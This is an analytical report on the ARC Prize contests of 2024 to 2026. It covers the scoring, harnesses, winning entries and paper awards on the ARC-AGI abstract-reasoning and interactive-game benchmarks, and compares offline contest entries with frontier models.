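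In the falling-cells task from the first section, for example, the three output grids contain 44 cells. Someone could describe them to a person who has the inputs by listing all 44 values or by sending a rule. "Everything moves to the bottom row" is a short rule, but it needs a list of corrections for the second and third pairs. "Everything falls until something stops it, except that 5s stay put" is longer but needs no corrections, so the whole message is shorter. A search that scores programs by the length of the whole message gives the first rule partial credit and can try to improve it, whereas a pass-or-fail check would discard it.

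AlexNot improves its programs with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the basic concepts that ARC assumes, guide the search towards likely changes. AlexNot ends with several plausible answers and an estimated probability for each, which suits a contest that allows two attempts.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 tasks in the public evaluation set, or 13.33%. The organizers had removed the tasks that the 2020 search programs could solve, but a better search can still solve some of the rest. Case and Danger say the result is on a par with the top three private scores of 2025. It is close to the third-place score of 12.64%, but the comparison favors AlexNot because its developers could study the public tasks, while nobody could study the private ones. Each task takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor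 time and costs $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of the $0.20 per task for a full contest run.

AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, so Case and Danger could run it together with NVARC's released model. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, which they take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The gain is probably real, since Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's model alone four times and never got above 29.86%. But it is only about 2.6 points, or three tasks, above the average of those four runs, and it comes from one run.

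If AlexNot had solved 13% of the hidden tasks, independently of which ones NVARC solved, it would have added more than nine points. It added less than a third of that. Either it did worse on the hidden tasks than on the public ones, or it mostly solved puzzles that NVARC could already solve. Combining the systems may also have lost some points, because each answer from AlexNot can displace one of NVARC's two.

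The 76-million-parameter network has about a fiftieth as many parameters as NVARC's model but beat NVARC's 2025 leaderboard score of 27.64% by eight points. At least some of the year's progress therefore did not depend on better language models.

### Where the rise came from

With the hardware unchanged since 2025, the proposed causes are better open models, better synthetic puzzles, checked programs and higher prizes. Nguyen and Trinh's results on the semi-private tasks allow a rough comparison of the first three:

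| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Train NVARC's 2025 model further on 1,920 real tasks | 28.96% | 31.72% |
| Then schedule its work better | 31.72% | 33.06% |
| Add synthetic tasks to the real-task model (best result) | 31.72% | 29.31% |
| Run Qwen3.8-27B more efficiently and train it on its own reasoning | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Switch to the larger pruned model with a program checker | 44.03% | 56.67% |

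Scores usually vary by two points between runs, so the small changes in the first three rows are less certain than the large ones below them. Nguyen and Trinh did not have enough repeated runs to estimate the variation for the Qwen models, but gains of 17 and 13 points are unlikely to be luck.

The table suggests that better open models were the main reason for the higher scores. A year of improvements to NVARC's approach added only about four points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 26.81% before Nguyen and Trinh trained it on any ARC puzzles, almost matching NVARC's 2025 leaderboard score, which had required more than 100,000 synthetic puzzles. Qwen's developers may have trained the model on similar puzzles, but contestants no longer had to do that training themselves to reach this level.

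Entrants needed both a good model and the engineering to fit it into the limits. The 17 points in the fourth row came almost entirely from using the same model better, including the scheduling and the checked programs. The models also improved during the contest, as the move from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 shows, so a team that had built good software around one could swap in the next.

Better models probably explain the recovery of program-writing too. In 2025 Trelis scored only 1.67% with it. In 2026, when Nguyen and Trinh asked their model to turn its own correct reasoning into a program, the program passed the check against the demonstrations for 832 of 929 inputs. Programs were checked this way in both years, but the 2026 model could usually work out the rule first, which made the code easy to write. The last row of the table doesn't separate the effect of the program checker from that of the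 larger model, so the checker's own contribution is uncertain.

The evidence on synthetic puzzles is negative, but it comes only from Nguyen and Trinh's own puzzles, and another team might have made better ones. The 76-million-parameter model needed training data, and few real tasks have been published.

Higher prizes explain less than they seem to, because the total for ARC-AGI-2 was slightly smaller than in 2025. However, the money that teams would receive even if nobody reached the target grew from $50,000 to $550,000, which may have helped to attract people. Across the two 2026 contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, both about six times the 2025 figures, but nobody has published how many teams entered the ARC-AGI-2 contest alone.

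A cause that all four teams shared is a more likely explanation than a larger number of entrants. More teams mean more chances of a good idea, but that alone would more likely produce one outlier than four teams above 85%, a score the previous year's winner missed by 61 points. Open models could be the shared cause, and so could methods that entrants publish for others to copy.

No published experiment explains the gap between 56.67% and 91.25%. The base model alone is unlikely to account for it. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% with no time limit, so an entry that only matched that score under the contest's limits would still be almost 50 points below Chen's. Chen either found a much stronger model that fits on the contest machine or got far more out of each model than Nguyen and Trinh did, perhaps by combining several methods that fail on different puzzles. Rerunning the winners' code with one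 part removed at a time, as Franzen and colleagues did with their 2024 system, could settle this.

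## What did the 2026 contest on interactive games show?

In the other 2026 contest, on ARC-AGI-3, programs play games without knowing the rules or the goal. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the private games. Between March and December, frontier systems' scores on the semi-private games rose from under 1% to 100%, but they came close to 100% only when the software around the model let it keep its earlier reasoning. Without that, the best system scored 81.2%.

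### How the games work

A game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player sees a new grid after each move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't matter. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organizers' technical report, a player has at most five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game offers some or all of these. In cd82, one of the public games, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the grid, without being told that the pattern is a target.

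Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The organizers had a program press random buttons a million times, and accepted a game only if the program never solved any level after the first.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The technical report describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Scores on different sets are therefore only roughly comparable.

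### How the score works

The score compares the number of moves a program makes with the number a person needed on first seeing the game. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on one system for playing the games, gives the formula in the organizers' scoring software for a level that the program completes:

```
level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)
```

Here h is the human baseline and a is the program's number of moves. A level that the program doesn't complete scores zero. (The technical report prints the 1.15 limit inside the square, which would allow scores up to 132%.) For a level with a baseline of 20 moves, the scores are:

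| Program's moves | Level score |
|---|---|
| 16 | 115% (156% before the limit) |
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

Only moves in the game count toward the score. As Banwait notes, a program can compute for as long as its time allows, or test a plan in its own simulation of the game, without losing points.

The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. A program that completed all six levels but took 25 moves for every 20 of the baseline would score 64%. If it failed the last level, it would score 64% of 15/21, or 46%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so no game can score more than 100%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

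About ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organizers originally used the second-best player as the baseline, which let one person's lucky early choice set the standard.

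A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. In the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

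In *momom2's shortform*, a forum critic compares the organizers' contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The critic argues the squared penalty makes the score close to a yes-or-no test of whether the AI matches the best human. The complaint about the human figure has some merit, since "100% solvable" means only that at least two people finished each game. But the penalty can't explain the low AI scores. The organizers stop a commercial model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so every level it completes scores at least 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore means the model completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

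The score does not show when a system plays better than humans. *VISTA* reports total moves separately because two runs can get the same score with different numbers of moves.

### The contest and The Duck

The organizers held a small trial contest in the summer of 2025, with three public and three hidden games. Tufa Labs also won this contest, scoring 12.58% with a neural network that predicted which moves would change the picture and tried those. The 2026 scoring was designed to penalize this kind of informed search, which wastes many moves.

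By June 2026 the team had a different kind of system, The Duck, which is built around Qwen3.6-27B and won $25,000 as the best open-source entry at the first milestone. According to ARC Prize, the program turns the game state into Python variables and gives the model a Python session that stays open throughout the game. The model repeatedly writes and runs code, makes a move and looks at the result. It can view the grid as an image or as text, and can zoom in on regions.

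A long game soon exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once, so The Duck deletes the oldest messages as it plays, keeping the instructions and the recent history. This lets it play indefinitely, but it loses any information from early in the game that isn't stored in its variables.

The third-placed entry, forge, provides some support for Tufa Labs' preference for simple software around the model. It included software for proposing and comparing several moves, but its best run had all of this switched off. Both forge and the runner-up, Reki, showed images of the game to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and asked it to pick the next move directly. The developer of forge found that scores on the public games did not predict scores on the hidden ones well.

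The second milestone, on 30 September, offered the same prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 as the first. Faisal's account of the final results does not describe the system Tufa Labs won with in December, so it is unclear how much of The Duck that system still contained.

A program could get the winning score of 72.56% by completing every level with about 17% more moves than the baseline, or by completing about 73% of the levels, by weight, in exactly the baseline number of moves. Either way, it is a strong result for a program that had about five minutes of one processor's time per game. It is also above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although that estimate is for the public games.

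Tufa Labs' top score was worth $40,000. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the $700,000 grand prize goes to the first eligible program that scores 100%, and carries over to the next annual contest if nobody wins it. Since a program can't score more than 100% in any game, it needs a perfect score in every game to win. Failing the last level of one six-level game would lower an otherwise perfect score by about half a percentage point, enough to miss the grand prize.

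### Frontier systems from March to December

When the benchmark launched in March, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. The organizers tested it with a harness in which they told the model only that it was playing a game and should try to win. They call the current version of this harness Standard. Since September they have also published results with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the model maker's methods for managing the model's memory.

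| Model | Result published, 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.40% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% | – |
| Grok-4.20 | March | 0.10% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
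| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures through September are for the semi-private games. The December figures come from Faisal, who does not say which set of games they are for, though the organizers test commercial models on the semi-private games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found patterns in the early failures by examining 160 records of play by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both models often saw what a move did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and played accordingly. Sometimes they completed a level by luck and carried a wrong theory of the game into the next one.

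### The two settings OpenAI changed

In July, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance and found that the harness was partly responsible. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. For example, if it had worked out that one key turned the bucket and that the pattern was the target, it would lose that information unless it had written it in the notes.

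The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 pictures fit. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so by the end of a level the model's history no longer included the start.

OpenAI changed both settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary of the main points the model has learned. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. OpenAI published only the combined result, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed.

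GPT-6 Astra's results show the effect on the semi-private games. ARC Prize tested it at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
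| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More thinking helped a lot with the Standard harness, presumably because it partly made up for the lost memory, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. More thinking also reduced the cost, since the model needed fewer moves. The model used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, a figure that must come from the adapter runs.

The harness explains only part of the progress, because the models also improved. Under the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

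### The Schema harness and others built for the games

Other developers went further than OpenAI and built software specifically for these games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harness called Schema, which has the model identify the objects in the grid and write the rules of the game as a program. Schema tests the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan moves. This can catch the kind of mistake Opus 4.7 made when it carried a wrong theory that had happened to work into the next level, though Schema can still keep a wrong theory if nothing has contradicted it yet.

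Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the official 13.3% on the same public games. With two Claude models, it scored 98.98%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. The later paper on the method, *Schema* (2026), also used only the public games, because the organizers don't release the others.

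Several other harnesses reached similar scores in July. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one at 100% for $2,986, another at 99.9% for $654 and a third at 99.0% for $400. The developers reported all three results, which are for the public games. The organizers warn against drawing strong conclusions from such scores. To show why, they published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people.

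### Which harness is the fair test?

The organizers say they use a minimal harness to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who prepared it for the games. They compare the model to a person who walks into a testing centre with no briefing and no tools. Using the same harness for every model also makes the results comparable.

The technical report supports this with an experiment. The organizers had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness came from Duke University, and its lead developer, Alexis Fox, later won the top 2026 paper award with co-authors. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. It scored 0% with or without the harness on bp35, the game that only two of 14 people finished. The organizers concluded that such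 gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game was among the original three, so the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

OpenAI argues that a test always measures the model together with its settings, and that its products don't use the old settings. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning available. Neither retained reasoning nor compaction contains any knowledge of the games, so the organizers' objection to hand-crafted strategies doesn't apply to them.

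The benchmark was built to test whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, and on that question OpenAI has the better argument. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so it makes little sense to deny this to the model. The Standard harness measures a narrower skill, how well a model can choose what to write down for itself. That is still useful for comparing models, especially now that adapter scores are too close to 100% to separate them. The organizers partly agree. They write in their testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and they report the results separately. Companies may still prefer the higher number. EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

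Tufa Labs was free to choose how its program stored and used information, so its 72.56% is best compared with the 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with an adapter, not with the 70.3% that the same model scored under the Standard harness. The offline program, running on one processor, was therefore about 27 points behind the best commercial system, though one was tested on private games and the other on semi-private games. The contest also weakens the organizers' claim that harnesses built for these games don't transfer, since Tufa Labs' entry did well on 55 games that its developers had never seen.

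## Which research did the paper awards reward?

Most of the paper awards have gone to new methods that scored well below the contest leaders. The top paper of 2025 described a network that solved about 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while NVARC won that year's contest with 24%. The top paper of 2026 described software for playing the interactive games and tested it mainly with commercial models that could not be used in the contest. Some of the rewarded ideas have appeared in high-scoring entries, most clearly the use of language models to write practice puzzles, but others have not.

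### How the organizers judge papers

Score prizes favour methods that teams have refined for a year or more. A new approach usually scores lower at first, and its inventors would gain little from writing it up if only scores earned money. The 2026 *Paper Prize* rules from ARC Prize therefore offer money for conceptual progress in understanding how to do well on ARC-AGI. A paper must describe a working entry in one of the two Kaggle contests, but the entry doesn't need a high score.

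Judges rate each paper from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria: accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. Accuracy depends on the entry's leaderboard score. Universality is whether the method works on other problems, and progress is how much the paper raises anyone's chance of reaching 85%. For theory, a paper has to explain why the method works as well as how.

The three highest-rated papers of 2026 were guaranteed $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000. The organizers could also award a further $375,000, at their discretion, to papers rated above 4.5. A paper needs more than 27 of the 30 possible points to average above 4.5, so even with full marks on the other five criteria it needs more than 2 out of 5 for accuracy. A paper whose idea barely works can therefore win a guaranteed prize but not a share of the larger pool. The organizers keep the ratings secret, so outsiders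 can't check how the judges weighed ideas against accuracy.

Most of the $450,000 budgeted for papers in 2026 probably went unspent. Apart from the unclaimed $700,000 grand prize, the budget also included about $850,000 for the two contests. Faisal reports that the organizers paid out nearly $1 million in all. If that included every contest prize except the grand prize, papers received around $150,000, half of it guaranteed.

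Chollet and colleagues report that paper submissions rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. Submissions reached 708 in 2026. The number of teams grew more slowly, so there was about one paper for every 30 teams in 2024, one for every 16 in 2025 and one for every 12 in 2026. The paper budget rose from $75,000 in 2025 to $450,000 in 2026.

### The 2024 papers

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, by Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues (2024), won first place. To compare induction and transduction fairly, they trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to write output grids. Language models had generated the puzzles by varying and recombining a small collection of human-written Python solutions.

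The two versions solved different tasks, and the difference persisted when the team repeated the training from other random starting points. The program-writing version did better on exact calculation and on rules with several steps, while the direct version did better on rules that depend on loosely defined visual features. In the falling-cells task, a program can calculate exactly where each cell stops, however far it falls. Direct prediction would be better suited to judging which of several ragged shapes looks most like a cross.

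The combined system therefore submits a program's answer if some program reproduces all the demonstration pairs, and otherwise uses the direct prediction. This way, it doesn't need to guess in advance what kind of task it has. Its score came close to the average person's 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues took second place for their study of test-time training, which mainly found that the altered copies and fresh weights for each task matter a great deal. Their best system also included the program-writing model from the first-place paper. The organizers measured the combined system at 62.8% on the public evaluation tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. This 15-point gap exceeds the ten points that the organizers treated as a sign of fitting to one set. Much of it is probably due to the public tasks being easier, since the ARChitects' 2024 system had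 an even larger gap.

Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane (2024) won third place with *Searching Latent Program Spaces*. Their network represents a rule as a list of numbers, called a latent program, instead of as code. One part of the network produces a list from a demonstration pair, and another part uses the list to turn an input grid into an output grid. On a new task, the system averages the lists from all the demonstration pairs, then adjusts the numbers in small steps to make the known outputs more probable. It then applies the adjusted list to the test input.

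Searching over a list of numbers allows gradual improvement because calculus gives the direction in which to change them. By contrast, changing one symbol in an incorrect Python program usually breaks it, and nothing indicates which change would help. The method also changes only the list and leaves the network's weights alone, so it adjusts far fewer numbers than test-time training does. The network with this search beat comparable networks without it, but scored far below the contest leaders.

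### The 2025 papers

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) won first place for the Tiny Recursive Model, the 7-million-parameter network that NVARC adapted for part of its entry. The network keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers. According to the passage that ARC Prize quotes, it updates the working numbers several times using the question and the current draft, then uses them to update the draft. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds. During training, it receives a correction after every round, so it learns to improve bad drafts as well as finish good ones.

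The network solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The ARChitects' 8-billion-parameter model, more than a thousand times as large, reached 71.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The small network needs more compute than its size suggests. It learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, so it has to train on the demonstration pairs of every puzzle it will face, and it therefore didn't fit in the contest's time limit without changes.

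It is also unclear how much the repeated revision contributes. Vakde reached 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with a small network that trains in much the same way but writes the answer once, cell by cell. The similar scores suggest this training matters more than the revision, although the networks also differ in other ways.

Second place went to Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer for a system called SOAR. It has an open language model write many Python programs for a task, then improve the most promising ones. SOAR then trains the model on its own attempts and searches again with the improved model. Most attempts fail, so SOAR uses the failed ones too, through the hindsight relabelling that Barbadillo also tried.

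SOAR solved up to 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without a hand-made language of grid operations or a collection of human solutions, which earlier program-writing systems had relied on. Its search requires thousands of programs per task, so it is hard to run on the contest machine.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu took third place with CompressARC, which starts from a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on a single puzzle. It has no other training data. Like AlexNot, it looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, but it adjusts a network's weights instead of searching through programs. The network turns a set of random numbers into an entire puzzle, including the missing answer grid. Training then minimizes, roughly,

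```
description length = information the network needs about this puzzle
                   + corrections to the known grids it gets wrong
```

The first term is a KL divergence, which measures how far the network's input numbers have to move away from pure noise to describe the puzzle. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output to match the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to the second term because its cells are unknown. The network fills it in with whatever its short description of the puzzle implies.

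CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% in ARC-AGI-2. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 240 hidden tasks of a contest run would take 80 hours, but the contest machine's four processors have only 48 hours between them. Still, its ARC-AGI-1 score is about what Wind's 2020 program achieved on the hidden tasks with 142 hand-written operations. Liao and Gu wrote no operations, though they designed the network to suit grids.

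ARC Prize added five runners-up at $2,500 each because the submissions were strong. Two of them, by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, also improve candidate solutions by repeatedly mutating and testing them. Berman's system writes the rules in plain English, while Pang's writes them in Python and adds useful pieces of code to a library as it goes.

The judges did not rank papers by score. Four of the eight honourable mentions, which carried no prize money, went to members of teams that finished in the contest's top five. One of the four was NVARC's paper on its winning system.

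### The 2026 winner

Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in 2026 for an approach that gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did and lets it search that record with code. The description fits *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which a team at Duke University published in July.

PRO-LONG keeps the full history of a long game instead of summarizing or deleting it, since a summary may leave out a detail that matters fifty moves later. Fox and colleagues' harness writes every move to a file, together with the model's stated plan, the score and the resulting grid. The file can grow to 320,000 lines. The model writes short programs to search it, for example to find every move that changed the score, and never reads it from beginning to end.

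Schema has models test their own simulators against the recorded moves. In one game, the model found a mismatch this way and corrected a rule in its simulator.

Fox and colleagues tested which parts mattered by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more and more tools, all with access to the file. The scores are averages on the 25 public games, with at most 500 moves per game:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
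| And searching them for text | 27.2% |
| And running Python | 38.3% |
| And writing and editing files | 41.2% |

With all of these tools but no record of the game, the same model scored 24.0%. The record therefore helps little if the model can only read it, and the gain comes from combining it with code. The model's own notes hardly mattered once it had the record. Deleting all its other files before every turn lowered its score by only half a point, while doing the same to the version without a record lowered the score by four points.

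The benefit varied a lot between games. In cd82, the game with the paint bucket, both versions did well, since the grid shows almost everything the player needs. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the version with the record scored 100% in all five runs, while the other averaged 34.2%.

Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, averaged 94.6% with PRO-LONG when it could make up to 2,000 moves per game, and cost about $1,500. When Fox and colleagues repeated some games and counted the better of the two runs, the average was 97.4% and the cost was $1,750. The Schema harness reached about 99%, but the runs its developers kept cost at least $6,447. All these results are for public games, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of the models they used came out after the benchmark, which may have helped those models.

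Results also varied greatly between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, but scored 60.1% when only the best of its five runs on each game counted. Comparing one system's best runs with another's average would therefore be misleading. Fox and colleagues used the same measure for each system they compared.

They also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The model played the same dungeon five times in a row and kept its record between games. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got equally far would go on to win. For GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it. For the open model Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. The record made only a modest difference in the first game, as one would expect if it helps mainly by keeping track of earlier mistakes. These results are fairly good evidence that the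 method isn't specific to ARC, which counts in its favor under the judges' universality criterion.

### Why a complete record helps

In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, three researchers at Amazon's cloud division (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) used PRO-LONG's loop unchanged and followed 4,786 programs that the models wrote during seven runs. When a model reached a new level, it abandoned 74% of the programs from earlier levels. Most of these programs contained details of the old level, such as its board size, and no longer worked. The model usually kept the general rule and wrote new code for it.

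A model can discard its programs because the record still contains all the evidence behind them. This is consistent with Fox and colleagues' finding that deleting files had only a small effect. An earlier system by Wu and colleagues kept written summaries instead, reducing 2,416 notes to 106. From a bar on the screen, it recorded a guess that its moves were limited, listed the guess under confirmed mechanics, and treated it as fact from then on. The system had no easy way to test a written sentence against the history, as it could have done with a program by running it.

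The record doesn't prevent every such mistake. In the most damaging error of the seven runs, the model wrote a number into its code that was right for one level and wrong for the next. It eventually solved this by changing the program so that it had to be given the number each time.

The method's score depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 5, the loop scored between 96.9% and 99.95% on the public games. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model of the size that contest entries can run, it scored between 6.8% and 8.4%, even on eight H100 processors. The runs also differed in their prompts and in how many moves the model could plan at once, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 90 points. Faisal gives no score for the offline entry that Fox and colleagues had to submit with their paper.

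### Which ideas reached the top entries?

| Award | Rewarded idea | Use in strong contest entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | Puzzles written by language models; programs combined with direct prediction | NVARC in 2025; Nguyen and Trinh in 2026 |
| 2024, second | Test-time training | The top three of 2025, two of which already used it |
| 2024, third | Searching a space of latent programs | None known |
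| 2025, first | Tiny Recursive Model | A small part of NVARC's 2025 entry |
| 2025, second | Training a model on its own search attempts | Nguyen and Trinh used a related method, with a small gain |
| 2025, third | Solving a puzzle by compressing it | AlexNot uses the same principle |
| 2026, first | Searching a complete record with code | Tufa Labs' The Duck is similar |

Li, Hu and colleagues probably influenced later winners the most. The ARChitects trained on their ARC-Heavy puzzles in both 2024 and 2025, and NVARC then used the same basic idea on a much larger scale. Li, Hu and colleagues also combined programs with direct predictions, but this had little effect until open models improved and Nguyen and Trinh paired the two in a similar way.

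The award for test-time training went to work on an idea that the two best entries of 2024 already used. Akyürek and colleagues contributed careful measurements, which MindsAI had not published at the time. The measurements helped anyone rebuilding the method, but it would have spread without them.

The awards for very small networks have so far led to more research than contest success. None of the known versions of the Tiny Recursive Model came near the top scores, and nothing published links the stronger 76-million-parameter model of 2026 to Jolicoeur-Martineau's design. Compression has also helped only a little so far. AlexNot, by Case and Danger, added two or three points to the score of NVARC's model.

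SOAR's method of learning from its own search has not transferred well to ARC-AGI-2, the harder benchmark. Barbadillo's version failed on the private tasks, and Nguyen and Trinh gained little by training their model on its own successful reasoning.

If Fox's work influenced the contest, it did so before it won a prize. The March technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes an early version of the Duke harness, which already let a model search its past moves with Python. On the three games available to the team, it needed about as many moves as people did. When The Duck won the first milestone in June, ARC Prize described it as similar to the Duke harness because both have the model write and run Python as it plays. This resemblance doesn't show that Tufa Labs copied the idea. The Duck can run Python, which gave the biggest gain in the GPT-5.5 test, but it lacks the Duke harness's complete record.

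Awards may also help by supporting people who go on to build better systems. Jean-François Puget was a runner-up in the 2024 paper awards with a small network designed for grids, and won the contest a year later with NVARC, which used a different method. Chen won money in both the score and paper tracks in 2026. It is still unclear whether the four systems above 85% drew on earlier prize papers, but their code is public, so anyone can look for borrowed parts.

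## How do compute-capped entries compare with frontier systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2?

In November 2024, the best programs under the contest's compute limits did as well on ARC-AGI-1 as systems that could spend a thousand times as much on computing. A few weeks later, OpenAI's o3 scored more than 20 points higher. On ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 contest winner was 30 points behind the best system without compute limits, while the 2026 winner was less than five points behind. In the table, the contest entries ran on the private set and the other systems on the semi-private set.

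| Date | Benchmark | Capped entry (private set) | Cost per task | Uncapped system (semi-private set) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects, 53.5% | $0.10 | Jeremy Berman, 53.6% | up to $100 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects, 53.5% | $0.10 | o3 preview, low setting, 75.7% | $200 |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects, 53.5% | $0.10 | o3 preview, high setting, 87.5% | about $34,000 |
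| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 24.03% | $0.20 | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 24.03% | $0.20 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness, 54% | $31 |
| Late 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, 91.25% | $0.21 | GPT-6.2, 95.8% | – |

The dollar figures were not all calculated the same way. Those for the contest entries are the value of the machine time divided by the number of tasks. Berman's $100 is the most the 2024 rules allowed on the hidden tasks, and the actual figure was probably lower. The $34,000 for o3's high setting is the low setting's cost multiplied by 172, because the high setting used 172 times as much computing. GPT-6.2's score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores without costs.

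The same list shows that Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026 and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July, so Chen's 91.25% in December was roughly five months behind the best commercial models.

### How Greenblatt and Berman searched for programs

When prompted directly for a single answer, the commercial models of 2024 did badly on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. GPT-4o solved 5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and OpenAI's o1-preview 18%, according to Chollet and colleagues. But Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with GPT-4o, and Berman reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having the model produce many guesses and using ordinary software to pick out the good ones.

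When programs failed on the demonstration pairs, Greenblatt's system showed the model the output of the most promising ones and prompted it to correct them. Suppose the model writes a program for the falling-cells task that lets every coloured cell fall. It gets the first two pairs right but three cells of the third wrong, because the 5 should have stayed where it was. The model has a good chance of finding the mistake when it sees this output beside the correct grid, whereas it might well repeat the mistake if it started from scratch.

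Berman's system repaired programs over several generations. It ranked them by how many demonstration pairs they reproduced, then by how many cells they got right, and put the best ones into the prompts for the next generation. It wrote at most about 500 programs per task, while Greenblatt's wrote thousands. The method alone doesn't explain the difference, because Berman's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already better at these puzzles than Greenblatt's.

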